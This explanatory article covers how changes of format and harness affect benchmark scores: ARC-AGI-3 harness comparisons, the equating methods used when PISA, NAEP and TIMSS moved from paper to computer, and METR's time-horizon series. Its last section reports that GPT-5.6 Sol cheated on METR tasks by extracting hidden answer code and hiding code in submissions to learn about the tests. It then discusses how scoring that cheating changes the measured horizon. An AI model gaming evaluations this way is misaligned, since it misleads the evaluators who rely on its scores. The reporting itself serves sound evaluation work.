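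The Provider Adapter's advantage in points more than doubles in the later levels, which fits the idea that forgetting does more damage as a game goes on. Its advantage in odds hardly changes, and Lencevicius found that the difference on that scale could be due to chance. The early levels may have been too easy to leave much room for improvement. Also, because levels come in a fixed order, each run can fail at only one, so these counts mostly reflect where the runs ended.

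A cap on credit for efficiency also limits Astra's score. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Without the cap, finishing a level in half the human number of actions would earn 4 points instead of 1.15. Savings beyond about 7% add nothing to the score, so distinguishing Astra from a model that needed 50% more actions would require comparing their action counts.

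### Which part of the second harness raises the score

Lencevicius, a researcher at Microsoft, tried to separate the changes OpenAI had made together by running Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games in four configurations.

| Private reasoning | Invitation to write notes | When the history is full | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | Yes | Drop old turns (Standard) | 9.2% |
| Discarded | Yes | Summarise | 63.1% |
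| Discarded | No | Summarise | 36.3% |
| Sent back | No | Summarise (Provider Adapter) | 71.8% |

Replacing the dropped turns with a summary closed 86% of the gap between the two official harnesses, and the score rose in all four games. Removing the invitation to take notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and sending back the private reasoning raised it by 36. He did not test notes and retained reasoning together, so it is unknown how much the reasoning helps a model that also takes good notes.

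Lencevicius acknowledges that the exact shares could easily change. Each average comes from one counted run per game. He ran one game twice in the Standard configuration and got 58% and 18%. He also replaced a failed run after seeing how far it had got. Counting the original run instead would cut the share of the gap he attributes to retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. All four games had a published gap of at least 20 points between the harnesses, so a typical game would probably show a smaller effect.

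His artificial test gives firmer evidence of how dropping turns does harm. In each episode, gpt-6-luna saw a fact early on and had to pick it from ten options after the harness had dropped the turn containing it. The model was right in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 (7.5%) when it couldn't, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A small Anthropic model showed the same contrast, with 200 and 0 correct answers.

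### The case for each harness

ARC Prize wants to compare models under the same minimal conditions. The Standard harness supplies everything needed to solve a game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that an artificial general intelligence, which could learn any skill as efficiently as a person can, should be able to succeed under these conditions. A common interface also prevents developers from raising their scores by building better software around their models.

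ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games for the "Human Intelligence Harness", into which the foundation put as much human knowledge as it could. Such knowledge may not carry over to other games. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 in a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

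This is a strong argument against harnesses built for particular games but a weak one against the Provider Adapter. Keeping a model's reasoning and summarising its history gives it no information about the games, and Astra scored its 99.9% on non-public games.

OpenAI bases its case on how it trains and sells its models. It trains them to solve long tasks with access to their earlier reasoning, and it keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Any developer can switch on the same two settings. A test that discards the reasoning therefore runs the model under conditions that it did not encounter in training and that most users will never see.

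The common harness also affects some models more than others. When the private reasoning disappears, a model that keeps its replies short loses much more than one that happens to write its conclusions in its replies. The comparison with people is slightly unequal too, because ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

However, OpenAI goes too far in recommending its own settings for comparing models. Developers manage long histories differently, so running each model with its own developer's features would help someone choose a product but wouldn't test the models under the same conditions. It would also require running every competitor that way, and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the Standard harness.

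ARC Prize now plans to publish both results with clear labels. To compare generations, it would also need to add the missing Provider Adapter scores for older models, starting with Sol. The Standard harness remains useful for measuring later progress because a successor to Astra could still gain 37.3 points in it, compared with 0.1 in the Provider Adapter harness. Some of the gain in the Standard harness might come from better note-taking.

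Lencevicius's experiment suggests a compromise in which the harness keeps the common text format and the invitation to take notes, but prompts every model to summarise its history before old turns disappear. This requires no special features from any provider, and in his four games it brought Gemini within 9 points of the Provider Adapter. It would need testing on more games and on several developers' models before being adopted as a standard.

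### Harnesses with files and code

Makers of agent software have reported still higher scores by adding tools. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level in the toolkit's harness. The harness saves the current grid and the game's full history in files. Opus 5 can search those files, write and run programs to test its ideas, and plan several actions at once. It wrote 734 scripts during the runs.

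The 99.95% is the vendor's own claim. It covers 25 games, which matches the size of the public set, though the post doesn't name the set. Strands Agents compares the result with Opus 5's official 30.16%, which comes from the semi-private games in the Standard harness. The 69.8-point difference therefore combines the effects of the tools, the memory and probably the different games. Strands Agents has published its code, so others can check the claim.

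Results from the public games alone show how much a harness can add. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that scored 13.3% and 38.3%, in an agent harness that runs code and keeps a memory between steps. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* claims that an agent built on GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels. Tools don't guarantee a high score, though. The community leaderboard also lists OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with memory and code execution, at 5.2%.

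These scores are weak evidence of how a system would perform on unfamiliar games, because a builder can study the public games and adjust the harness until it works on them. ARC Prize does not verify community results by default. When it does, it runs the system on the semi-private games and accepts the score only if it falls within 15 points of the public score.

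## School tests that moved from paper to computer

When a benchmark's format changes, testers can often run an old model again, but nobody can retest the 15-year-olds of 2012. Education researchers have had to find other ways to continue a series of results after a change of format, and three large assessments needed these methods when they moved from paper to computer.

PISA is the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, which dozens of countries take every three years. Most of those countries switched to computers in 2015. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils, and its mathematics and reading tests for grades 4 and 8 switched in 2017. TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for the same two grades, began its switch in 2019. In all three assessments, questions were on average harder on a screen than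 on paper. Researchers call this kind of format effect a mode effect.

### Linking through shared pupils or shared questions

Linking is any statistical method that relates scores from one test or format to scores from another. Equating, the strictest kind, makes the two sets of scores interchangeable. For any kind of linking, the two forms of the test must have pupils or questions in common.

| Design | Who takes what | What has to be true |
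|---|---|---|
| Same people | Every pupil takes both forms, half of them in each order | Practice and tiredness matter equally in both orders |
| Random halves | Chance decides which form each pupil takes | The two halves are equally able |
| Anchor items | Different groups take different forms that share some questions | The shared questions are equally hard in both forms |

With random halves, any difference in scores comes from the forms or from chance. Linear equating removes the difference by matching the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. A score of x on the computer form corresponds to this score on paper:

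y = μ(paper) + [σ(paper) / σ(computer)] × [x − μ(computer)]

Suppose 1,000 pupils take the paper form and average 60 points with a standard deviation of 12. Another 1,000 take the computer form and average 56 with a standard deviation of 10. A computer score of 66 is one standard deviation above the mean, so it converts to a paper score of 72, and a computer score of 46 converts to 48. Adding the four-point difference between the means would have given 70 and 50, too low for the strong pupil and too high for the weak one.

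The link is an estimate. In this example, its standard error is about 0.5 points at the mean and, if scores are normally distributed, 0.9 points two standard deviations away. Giving the same pupils both forms is far more efficient, for the same reason that pairing AI results by task is. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two forms, about 200 pupils would measure the difference between the means as precisely as those 2,000 do.

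Most tests connect one year with the next through anchor items, the questions that both years share. Suppose last year's pupils got 65% of these questions right and this year's get 62%. Testers would conclude that this year's pupils are weaker and adjust for it. But if this year's pupils saw the questions on a screen instead of on paper, and the screen lowered their scores by four percentage points, they are really slightly better, and testers couldn't tell this from the two percentages alone.

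### Item response theory

Large assessments rarely give every pupil the same questions, so they don't work with simple percentages. They use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil on one scale. In a common version, the chance that a pupil answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

where θ is the pupil's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1, a pupil one unit more able has a 73% chance. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same a.

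To look for mode effects, testers give the same question to random halves on paper and on a screen. They assume that the halves are equally able and estimate how much the screen changes the log odds of a correct answer:

log[P/(1 − P)] = a(θ − b) − d

A question with d = 0.3 is harder on screen, so a pupil with a 50% chance of answering it correctly on paper has a 43% chance on the computer. Questions whose d is indistinguishable from zero stay in the anchor. The others get a separate difficulty for each mode. They still help to compare pupils who took the test in the same mode, but they no longer help to place the computer scores on the paper scale.

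### NAEP kept a paper test running

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency responsible for NAEP, expected a mode effect, so in 2017 it tested most pupils on tablets and gave a random subsample in the same schools the complete 2015 paper test. In a letter to Louisiana's superintendent of education, NCES (2018) reported national samples of roughly 150,000 pupils on tablets and 40,000 on paper in each subject and grade.

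NCES's *About the NAEP Reading Assessment* describes a link with two steps. Shared questions connected the 2017 paper results with the 2015 results, since both tests were on paper. The random groups then connected the tablet results with the paper results in 2017. NCES's *2019 NAEP Transition to DBA and Mode Evaluation* describes the second step in detail for grade 12, which switched in 2019. The analysts set the mean and standard deviation of the tablet scores equal to those of the paper scores, as in the example above, and added the linking error to the trend's margin of error. They did not use the adapted questions as an anchor between the modes because earlier transitions had shown that such questions became harder on a screen.

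The average share of correct answers was higher on paper in every case.

| Paper minus tablet, in percentage points | Grade 4 (2017) | Grade 8 (2017) | Grade 12 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Reading | 5.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

With the second step, the national trend in fourth-grade reading was nearly flat over two years instead of showing a large apparent decline. *Digital Assessment Mode Effects in K-12*, an analysis of about 930,000 NAEP pupils in six subjects, also found larger effects in the lower grades and the largest in fourth-grade reading.

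A national link sets the average mode effect to zero for the country, but not for each state. Louisiana's superintendent, John White, questioned the results before their release. According to Chalkbeat's *Did computer testing muddle this year’s NAEP results*, he was concerned about pupils with less experience of digital tests, and his state's scores had fallen by about five points in both fourth-grade subjects. NCES replied with estimates based on the Louisiana pupils who had taken the paper version. These put the state's fourth-grade reading score at 214 instead of the reported 211, so the tablets might explain three of the five points. In fourth-grade mathematics, the paper estimate was half a point lower than the tablet score. Neither difference was statistically significant.

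That is weak reassurance for a single state, because only about 500 pupils per state took each paper test. If scores within a state have a standard deviation of 35 points, the difference between 500 pupils on paper and 2,200 on tablets has a standard error of at least 1.7 points. A real effect of three points would often go undetected.

Some states probably had a mode effect of their own, though nobody can tell which. NCES compared paper and tablet scores in 52 states and other jurisdictions, in two subjects and two grades, and 21 of the 208 differences were significant. Only two remained significant after it corrected for the number of comparisons, and it considered the variation largely consistent with chance. But chance alone should produce only about ten significant differences at the usual 5% level. If the comparisons were independent, 21 or more would occur about 0.2% of the time.

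For 13 of the 21 differences, the state's trend led to the same conclusion on paper and on tablets. In seven of the other eight, the trend looked better on tablets, so there is little sign that the switch generally made states look worse. Still, *The 74's The 2017 NAEP Results (2018)*, a memo published alongside the scores, reasonably called comparisons between states "not straightforward", though it described the national trend as essentially flat.

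On NAEP's writing test, eighth-graders who used tablets in 2017 did worse than pupils who used laptops in either 2011 or 2017. NCES ran a comparability study to bridge the two devices, but could not determine from it whether the device alone was responsible or whether the pupils also differed in writing skill.

In 2024, a later and simpler bridge study gave random groups of twelfth-graders identical mathematics and reading tests on either the older Surface Pro tablets or new Chromebooks. *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study*, by Donoghue and Xu, reports differences of 0.1 percentage points in mathematics and 0.2 in reading, both smaller than their standard errors. Because the groups were random, NAEP could check that the questions were about equally hard on both devices before using them as an anchor between the two.

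### PISA relied on a trial the year before

PISA measured the effect of switching from paper to computer in a 2014 field trial. The OECD's *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* (2016) describes a target of 1,950 pupils in 25 to 30 schools per country, and 58 national centres took part in both modes. Within each school, 23% of the pupils were to answer questions from earlier PISA rounds on paper, 35% the same questions on a computer, and 42% new questions on a computer. In the main test a year later, the countries that had switched used only computers, so they had no paper group for comparison.

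The OECD compared several descriptions of the mode effect. A single shift for all questions fitted the data poorly, because some questions became much harder on the screen and a few became easier. A separate shift for each question fitted much better. The OECD also let the effect differ between pupils by adding a second ability, such as skill with computers. This improved the fit only slightly and barely changed the pupils' estimated scores (the correlation was 0.999), so the OECD kept the simpler description.

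The OECD then built its anchor from the questions with no detectable mode effect: 61 in science, 51 in mathematics and 65 in reading (Jerrim, Micklewright and colleagues, 2018, *PISA 2015*). It used this anchor to place the 2015 results on the old scale and continue every country's trend, applying the same correction to all countries.

Jerrim and colleagues checked the result with field trial data from about 3,400 pupils in Germany, Ireland and Sweden. They compared paper and computer scores first on all the old questions and then only on the anchor questions, where the difference should have disappeared. The table gives their science results in PISA points, where 100 points is about one standard deviation.

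| Computer minus paper, science | Germany | Ireland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All old questions | −25 | −11 | −7 |
| Anchor questions only | −19 | −10 | −3 |

In mathematics and reading, the correction shrank the gap from 9–18 points to 4–9. Most of the remaining differences were not statistically significant, but all nine were in the same direction. Jerrim and colleagues concluded that the correction removed only part of the effect, and they advised caution about science trends. FFT Education Datalab's 2018 blog post on the findings, *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison*, equates 20 points with about six months of schooling and criticises the OECD for publishing little about how well its correction worked.

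### What the German trial does to the German trend

Germany's science score fell from 524 points in 2012 to 509 in 2015, a large drop for three years. *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* (Robitzsch, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much of the drop came from the switch to computers, using the German field trial to link the two tests. The paper half of the trial shared questions with the 2012 test, and the computer half shared questions with the 2015 test. Students were assigned to the halves at random, so comparing their results linked the paper and computer formats. The paper repeats the calculation with several statistical methods.

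| Link between 2012 and 2015 | Change in German science score |
|---|---|
| The OECD's published result | −15 |
| All shared questions, no correction for mode | −13 to −21 |
| The OECD's anchor questions only | −10 to −18 |
| German field trial as the bridge | +4 to +7 |

Using the bridge removes the fall, and in mathematics the published fall of 8 points becomes a change of between −1 and +2 points. PISA also replaced the Rasch model in 2015 with one in which discrimination can vary between items, but Robitzsch and colleagues found that this made little difference to the trends.

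The bridged result is less certain than it looks. Only about 340 German pupils answered science questions in each mode, so the mode effect has a standard error of 8 points. The standard errors of the bridged trends include only 3.0 to 4.2 points for the sampling of pupils, so they can't fully include the bridge's uncertainty. A real fall of ten points is still possible. The two critiques don't confirm each other on Germany, because both use the same trial.

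The OECD had addressed country differences in 2016, before either critique appeared. After its correction, paper and computer averages within a country differed no more than the averages of two random sets of schools. The difference between paper and computer was significant in two of the 57 national samples for mathematics, one for reading and three for science. The OECD added that the samples were small and unrepresentative, and that small or moderate effects could have been missed.

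In a sample of the planned size, about 300 pupils answered science questions on paper and four times as many on a computer. If abilities have a standard deviation of one unit on the log-odds scale, a rough calculation gives each country's estimated mode effect a standard error of 0.06. The OECD found a standard deviation of 0.06 between countries, so chance could explain nearly all the variation, which supports using the same correction for every country. But 0.06 is worth about 6 points on the PISA scale, and the OECD required a difference of 3.1 standard errors because it was testing so many countries. An effect of 20 points in one country would have had only an even chance of being detected, so the trial can't confirm that any single country's trend is reliable.

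The choice of anchor could also leave a small effect from the switch in every country's scores. With about 3,000 answers per question, a difference of one or two percentage points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Most questions were harder on the computer, so the questions that passed the check were probably a little harder too. A difference of two percentage points on every anchor question would amount to about 8 PISA points. The average science score across OECD countries fell by 8 points between 2012 and 2015. An effect too small to disqualify any single question could therefore have caused the fall, though the matching figures don't prove that it did.

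Germany ran another study comparing paper and computer tests alongside PISA 2018. *National add-on study on mode effects in PISA 2018*, from the education research institute DIPF, reports that both modes measured the same ability but that questions were still somewhat harder on the computer.

### TIMSS tested the same pupils twice, then added a bridge

TIMSS used two of the designs in turn. In 2017, two years before the main test, *The TIMSS 2019 Item Equivalence Study* (Fishbein, Martin and colleagues, 2018) tested 16,894 fourth-graders in 24 countries and 9,164 eighth-graders in 11. The pupils answered questions both on paper and on computer, in varied order. Fishbein and colleagues found that the switch to computer left what the tests measured mostly unchanged but made the questions harder, more so in mathematics than in science.

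To continue its trend, TIMSS collected paper "bridge" data in 2019 in addition to running the pilot. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *Implementing the TIMSS 2019 Scaling Methodology* explains that analysts connected the 2019 paper scale with 2015, then linked the computer results to that paper scale. Von Davier, Foy and colleagues could then compare the two modes within individual countries in *Examining eTIMSS Country Differences*. Analysts could therefore check a country's suspicious 2019 trend against paper results from the same year, whereas PISA had only its trial from the year before.

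### Five conditions for equating

Placing computer scores on the paper scale does not make the two interchangeable. Specialists usually set five conditions before they call a link equating.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Same construct | Both forms measure the same ability |
| Equal reliability | Both forms measure it equally precisely |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other form and back returns the original score |
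| Equity | A test-taker has no reason to prefer either form |
| Same link in every group | The conversion is the same for boys and girls, or for Germany and Sweden |

Predicting one score from the other by regression isn't symmetric, because each prediction pulls the score towards the average. In the earlier example, linear equating converts a computer score of 66 to a paper score of 72, and converts 72 back to 66. With a correlation of 0.8, regression predicts a paper score of 69.6 from a computer score of 66, but predicts a computer score of 62.4 from a paper score of 69.6.

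There is good but incomplete evidence that the paper and computer tests measure the same thing. In the PISA trial, question difficulty on paper and on computer correlated at 0.94, so questions that were hard on paper were usually hard on a computer. However, if weak computer skills made every question harder by the same amount, the correlation would not change. PISA also introduced interactive science questions in 2015, which may have changed what the test measures, separately from the move to computer.

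Equity is the hardest condition to meet because, taken literally, it holds only for forms so similar that they don't need equating. A link can make the average pupil indifferent between the paper and computer forms, but a slow typist will still prefer paper.

Testers can check whether the link is the same in every group. In NAEP's grade 12 transition, NCES compared linked tablet scores with paper scores for 13 groups in two subjects and reported no significant difference. English learners scored 4.6 points lower on tablets in reading, with a standard error of 2.1. That would be significant on its own, but chance produces about one such result in 26 comparisons. In Sweden, one of the three countries that Jerrim and colleagues studied, the computer version of the science test lowered boys' scores by 0.23 standard deviations and raised girls' by 0.08. The difference between these effects was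 statistically significant, but the OECD found no significant differences of this kind in any of its national samples.

### Which conditions hold for AI models

Testing the same subject twice is much easier with a model than with a pupil. A model with fixed weights and no memory between runs doesn't learn from the first test or tire before the second, so the order of the tests doesn't matter. METR could therefore rerun models when it moved its time-horizon series to new software. Symmetry depends only on the formula, so it also holds for models. More runs can also reduce random variation in scores from the less reliable format.

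It is less certain for AI models than for pupils that a test measures the same construct after its format changes. A tablet changes how a pupil enters an answer, but a new harness may do part of the task for the model. For example, taking notes helps a model under ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, but notes are less necessary under a harness that keeps the model's reasoning.

The link is also harder to estimate for AI models because there are so few of them. The standard error of a standard deviation is about 0.4% of its value with 40,000 pupils, but about 35% with five independent models. Models are seldom independent. Successive versions from one developer share training methods and often data, so five of them carry less information than five unrelated models. The newest model also usually scores near the top of the range, where the error of a linear link is largest.

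The most serious problem is that the link differs between models. Starace ran all five of his models on GAIA in both the ReAct and planner-executor harnesses. Linear equating based on those five converts Claude Opus 4.7's 55.8% in ReAct to 67.4% in planner-executor, but Opus scored 82.4%. The same formula predicts 97.7% for GPT-5.5, which scored 82.2%. These predictions are off by about 15 points in opposite directions, even though both models' scores were used to calculate the link. The error could be larger for a model whose scores were not used.

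Anchor tasks have similar weaknesses. A new tool may make a task easier for recent models but not for older ones, and a public task becomes easier for any model that saw the answer in training. Both problems also affect item response models fitted to benchmark results, because these assume that a task is equally difficult for every AI model.

Backfilling avoids these problems while the old model is still available. Otherwise, models of the same generation are the safest substitutes, and the differences between their format effects give some idea of how wrong the conversion could be.

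## METR's time horizon: moving a running series to new software and new tasks

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR proposed the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and has kept adding new models to the same chart. In January 2026 it changed the tasks and the software behind the chart at the same time, and reran some of the models to check how much each change had affected the results.

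### From test runs to a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks: 66 very short software tasks from SWAA, 157 longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity from HCAST, and 5 machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. According to METR's chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long most of the tasks take people by paying professionals to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest, it mainly uses experts' estimates. An agent attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

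METR then fits a curve to each model's results. Its explanation of the method, which METR published in March 2026, gives the formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(log h − log t)])

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles item response theory, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The formula is easier to read as odds:

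odds of success = (h/t)^β

If h is two hours and β is 1, the model's odds of success on a two-hour task are even. On a half-hour task they are 4 to 1, a success rate of 80%, so the model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If β were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be 7.5 minutes.

Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by 1/√(family size). A family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task. METR computes the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the families, the tasks and the attempts.

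Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the time an agent spends working. It also doesn't divide tasks cleanly into those an agent can do and those it can't. METR once put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

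### Old tasks in both systems

For version 1.1 of the series, METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. Many of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were easy to exploit. For 26 tasks, METR changed its estimate of how long a person needs, which can change a model's horizon even if the model's results stay the same. The 102 unchanged tasks make up less than half of the new suite.

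METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, a framework it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. To isolate the effect of the software, it ran five models on the old tasks in both frameworks.

| 50% horizon, old tasks | Vivaria | Inspect | Inspect / Vivaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 1.05 |
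| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | 0.93 |

Ratios suit this measure better than differences, because three minutes is a third of GPT-4o's horizon but only 1% of Opus 4.5's. The geometric mean of the five ratios is about 0.94, so the switch from Vivaria to Inspect shortened horizons by 6% on average. But GPT-4o's horizon fell 35% and Sonnet 4.5's rose 34%, which largely cancel out in the average. Measured progress from GPT-4o to Sonnet 4.5 was 13-fold in Vivaria and 27-fold in Inspect, a difference of about one doubling.

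Five models are also too few to estimate the average effect precisely. If they were a random sample of models, a 95% interval for the average ratio would run from about 0.67 to 1.31.

Part of the spread is due to chance. When METR compared each model's results task by task, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference, even though Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by a larger factor than o3's. If the software had no effect on any model and the tests were independent, two or more significant results out of five would occur only about 2% of the time. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts.

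Average scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher in Inspect on 31. METR also attributes this imbalance to GPT-4o and o3. Only three tasks showed a significant difference when tested individually, but a test with five models can detect only a large effect on a single task.

METR also ran three of the models on the new tasks in both systems, which fills all four cells for each of them.

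| 50% horizon, in minutes | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the new tasks and random variation, and a relatively small share to the software. The results for o3 support this. Its horizon grew by 27% overall, and the new tasks lengthened it by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect. The split is less clear for GPT-4o. Changing the software alone shortened its horizon by 35% on the old tasks and by about 17% on the new ones, but METR rounded the new-task figures to whole minutes, so the true loss there could be close to zero.

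### What the new tasks did to the trend

METR published horizons in both versions for the following models.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
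| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

METR measures progress by doubling time, the number of days it takes for the leading models' horizon to double. An update that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time, but this one shortened the horizons of the oldest models in the table and lengthened those of the newer ones, making the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises estimated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

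Both versions include the same models, so the steeper trend is not evidence that AI progress changed during January 2026. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite an improvement and accepts that the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

The 95% intervals for the two doubling times, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days, overlap widely. However, METR notes that the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share many tasks. The sets of models behind the two trends also differ somewhat. It is unknown how much of GPT-5's 55% gain came from the software, because METR did not compare GPT-5 on the same tasks in both systems.

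The update made the newest horizons more precise. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its horizon. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

The blog post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* called the faster estimates the most relevant news in the update and gave METR's old doubling time as seven months. That figure covers 2019 to 2025, and version 1.1 leaves it unchanged. For the period since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days in version 1 and 89 days in version 1.1. The drop from 196 days for the full period to 89 days since 2024 therefore reflects both a later starting date and the new version. On a logarithmic scale, the later starting date accounts for about three-quarters of the drop and the new version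 for the rest.

### Models that METR did not run again

METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models in version 1. Developers had withdrawn some of the others. Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the harness. Others were far behind the best models at release, so new results for them would hardly have affected the trend.

METR ran o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models, but only in Vivaria. In version 1, the November 2023 GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March model's, but in version 1.1 it was only 3% longer. If METR tested the November model in Inspect, which shortened GPT-4o's horizon, the difference in software could account for part of the fall from 57% to 3%.

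Converting a withdrawn model's old horizon is a poor substitute for a new run. A tester could multiply the old horizon by 0.94 to correct for the change of software. Based on the five models that METR ran in both systems, the 95% prediction interval for one more model would run from about 0.4 to 2.1 times its old horizon. The change of tasks would widen the interval further.

METR instead used a "stitched" trend, which combines the version 1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with version 1.1 horizons for later models. Its doubling time is 196.5 days, compared with 195.8 in version 1. The two figures are close partly because both trends contain the same three early points, which strongly influence the slope.

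The stitched trend assumes that the three early models would keep about the same horizons on the new tasks and in the new software. The results for GPT-4 give some reason to doubt this. If all three horizons were half as long, the doubling time would fall to roughly 180 days. This error is modest because the trend covers more than 12 doublings, and halving the first few points adds only about one more. The same mistake would matter much more over a shorter period.

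### Recalculating the horizons from stored results

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

A shallow curve exaggerates the horizon of a strong model because few tasks are long enough to show where it starts to fail. Suppose the data show only that a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. The curve then reaches 50% at 8 hours with a β of 1, and at 11.3 hours with a β of 0.8. The mistake therefore favoured newer generations, even though METR applied the same formula to every model.

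This kind of change is cheap to backfill. Fitting a curve requires only the stored results, so METR could correct withdrawn models too.

The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR also found that the estimate depends heavily on reasonable choices in the analysis.

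One experiment counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This can only improve a model's record, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. Fitting other plausible curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by as much as 35%.

Task selection can matter as much. About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' horizons by no more than 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference comes from RE-Bench. On four of its problems, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine because Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of optimisation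 problem. Even if they are genuine, a handful of tasks can greatly change the measured gap between these two models.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect single horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in those times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies all the horizons by a similar factor has little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which might affect the doubling time.

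Doublings at different points on the chart also represent different gains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI models. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lee gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, so most of the growth between them was in the range where longer tasks were barely harder.

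### Cheating and the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended on the scoring rule. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests.

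| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. At the doubling time of 131 days, that is about 20 months of progress.

Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model for finding the shortcut. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval becomes so wide.

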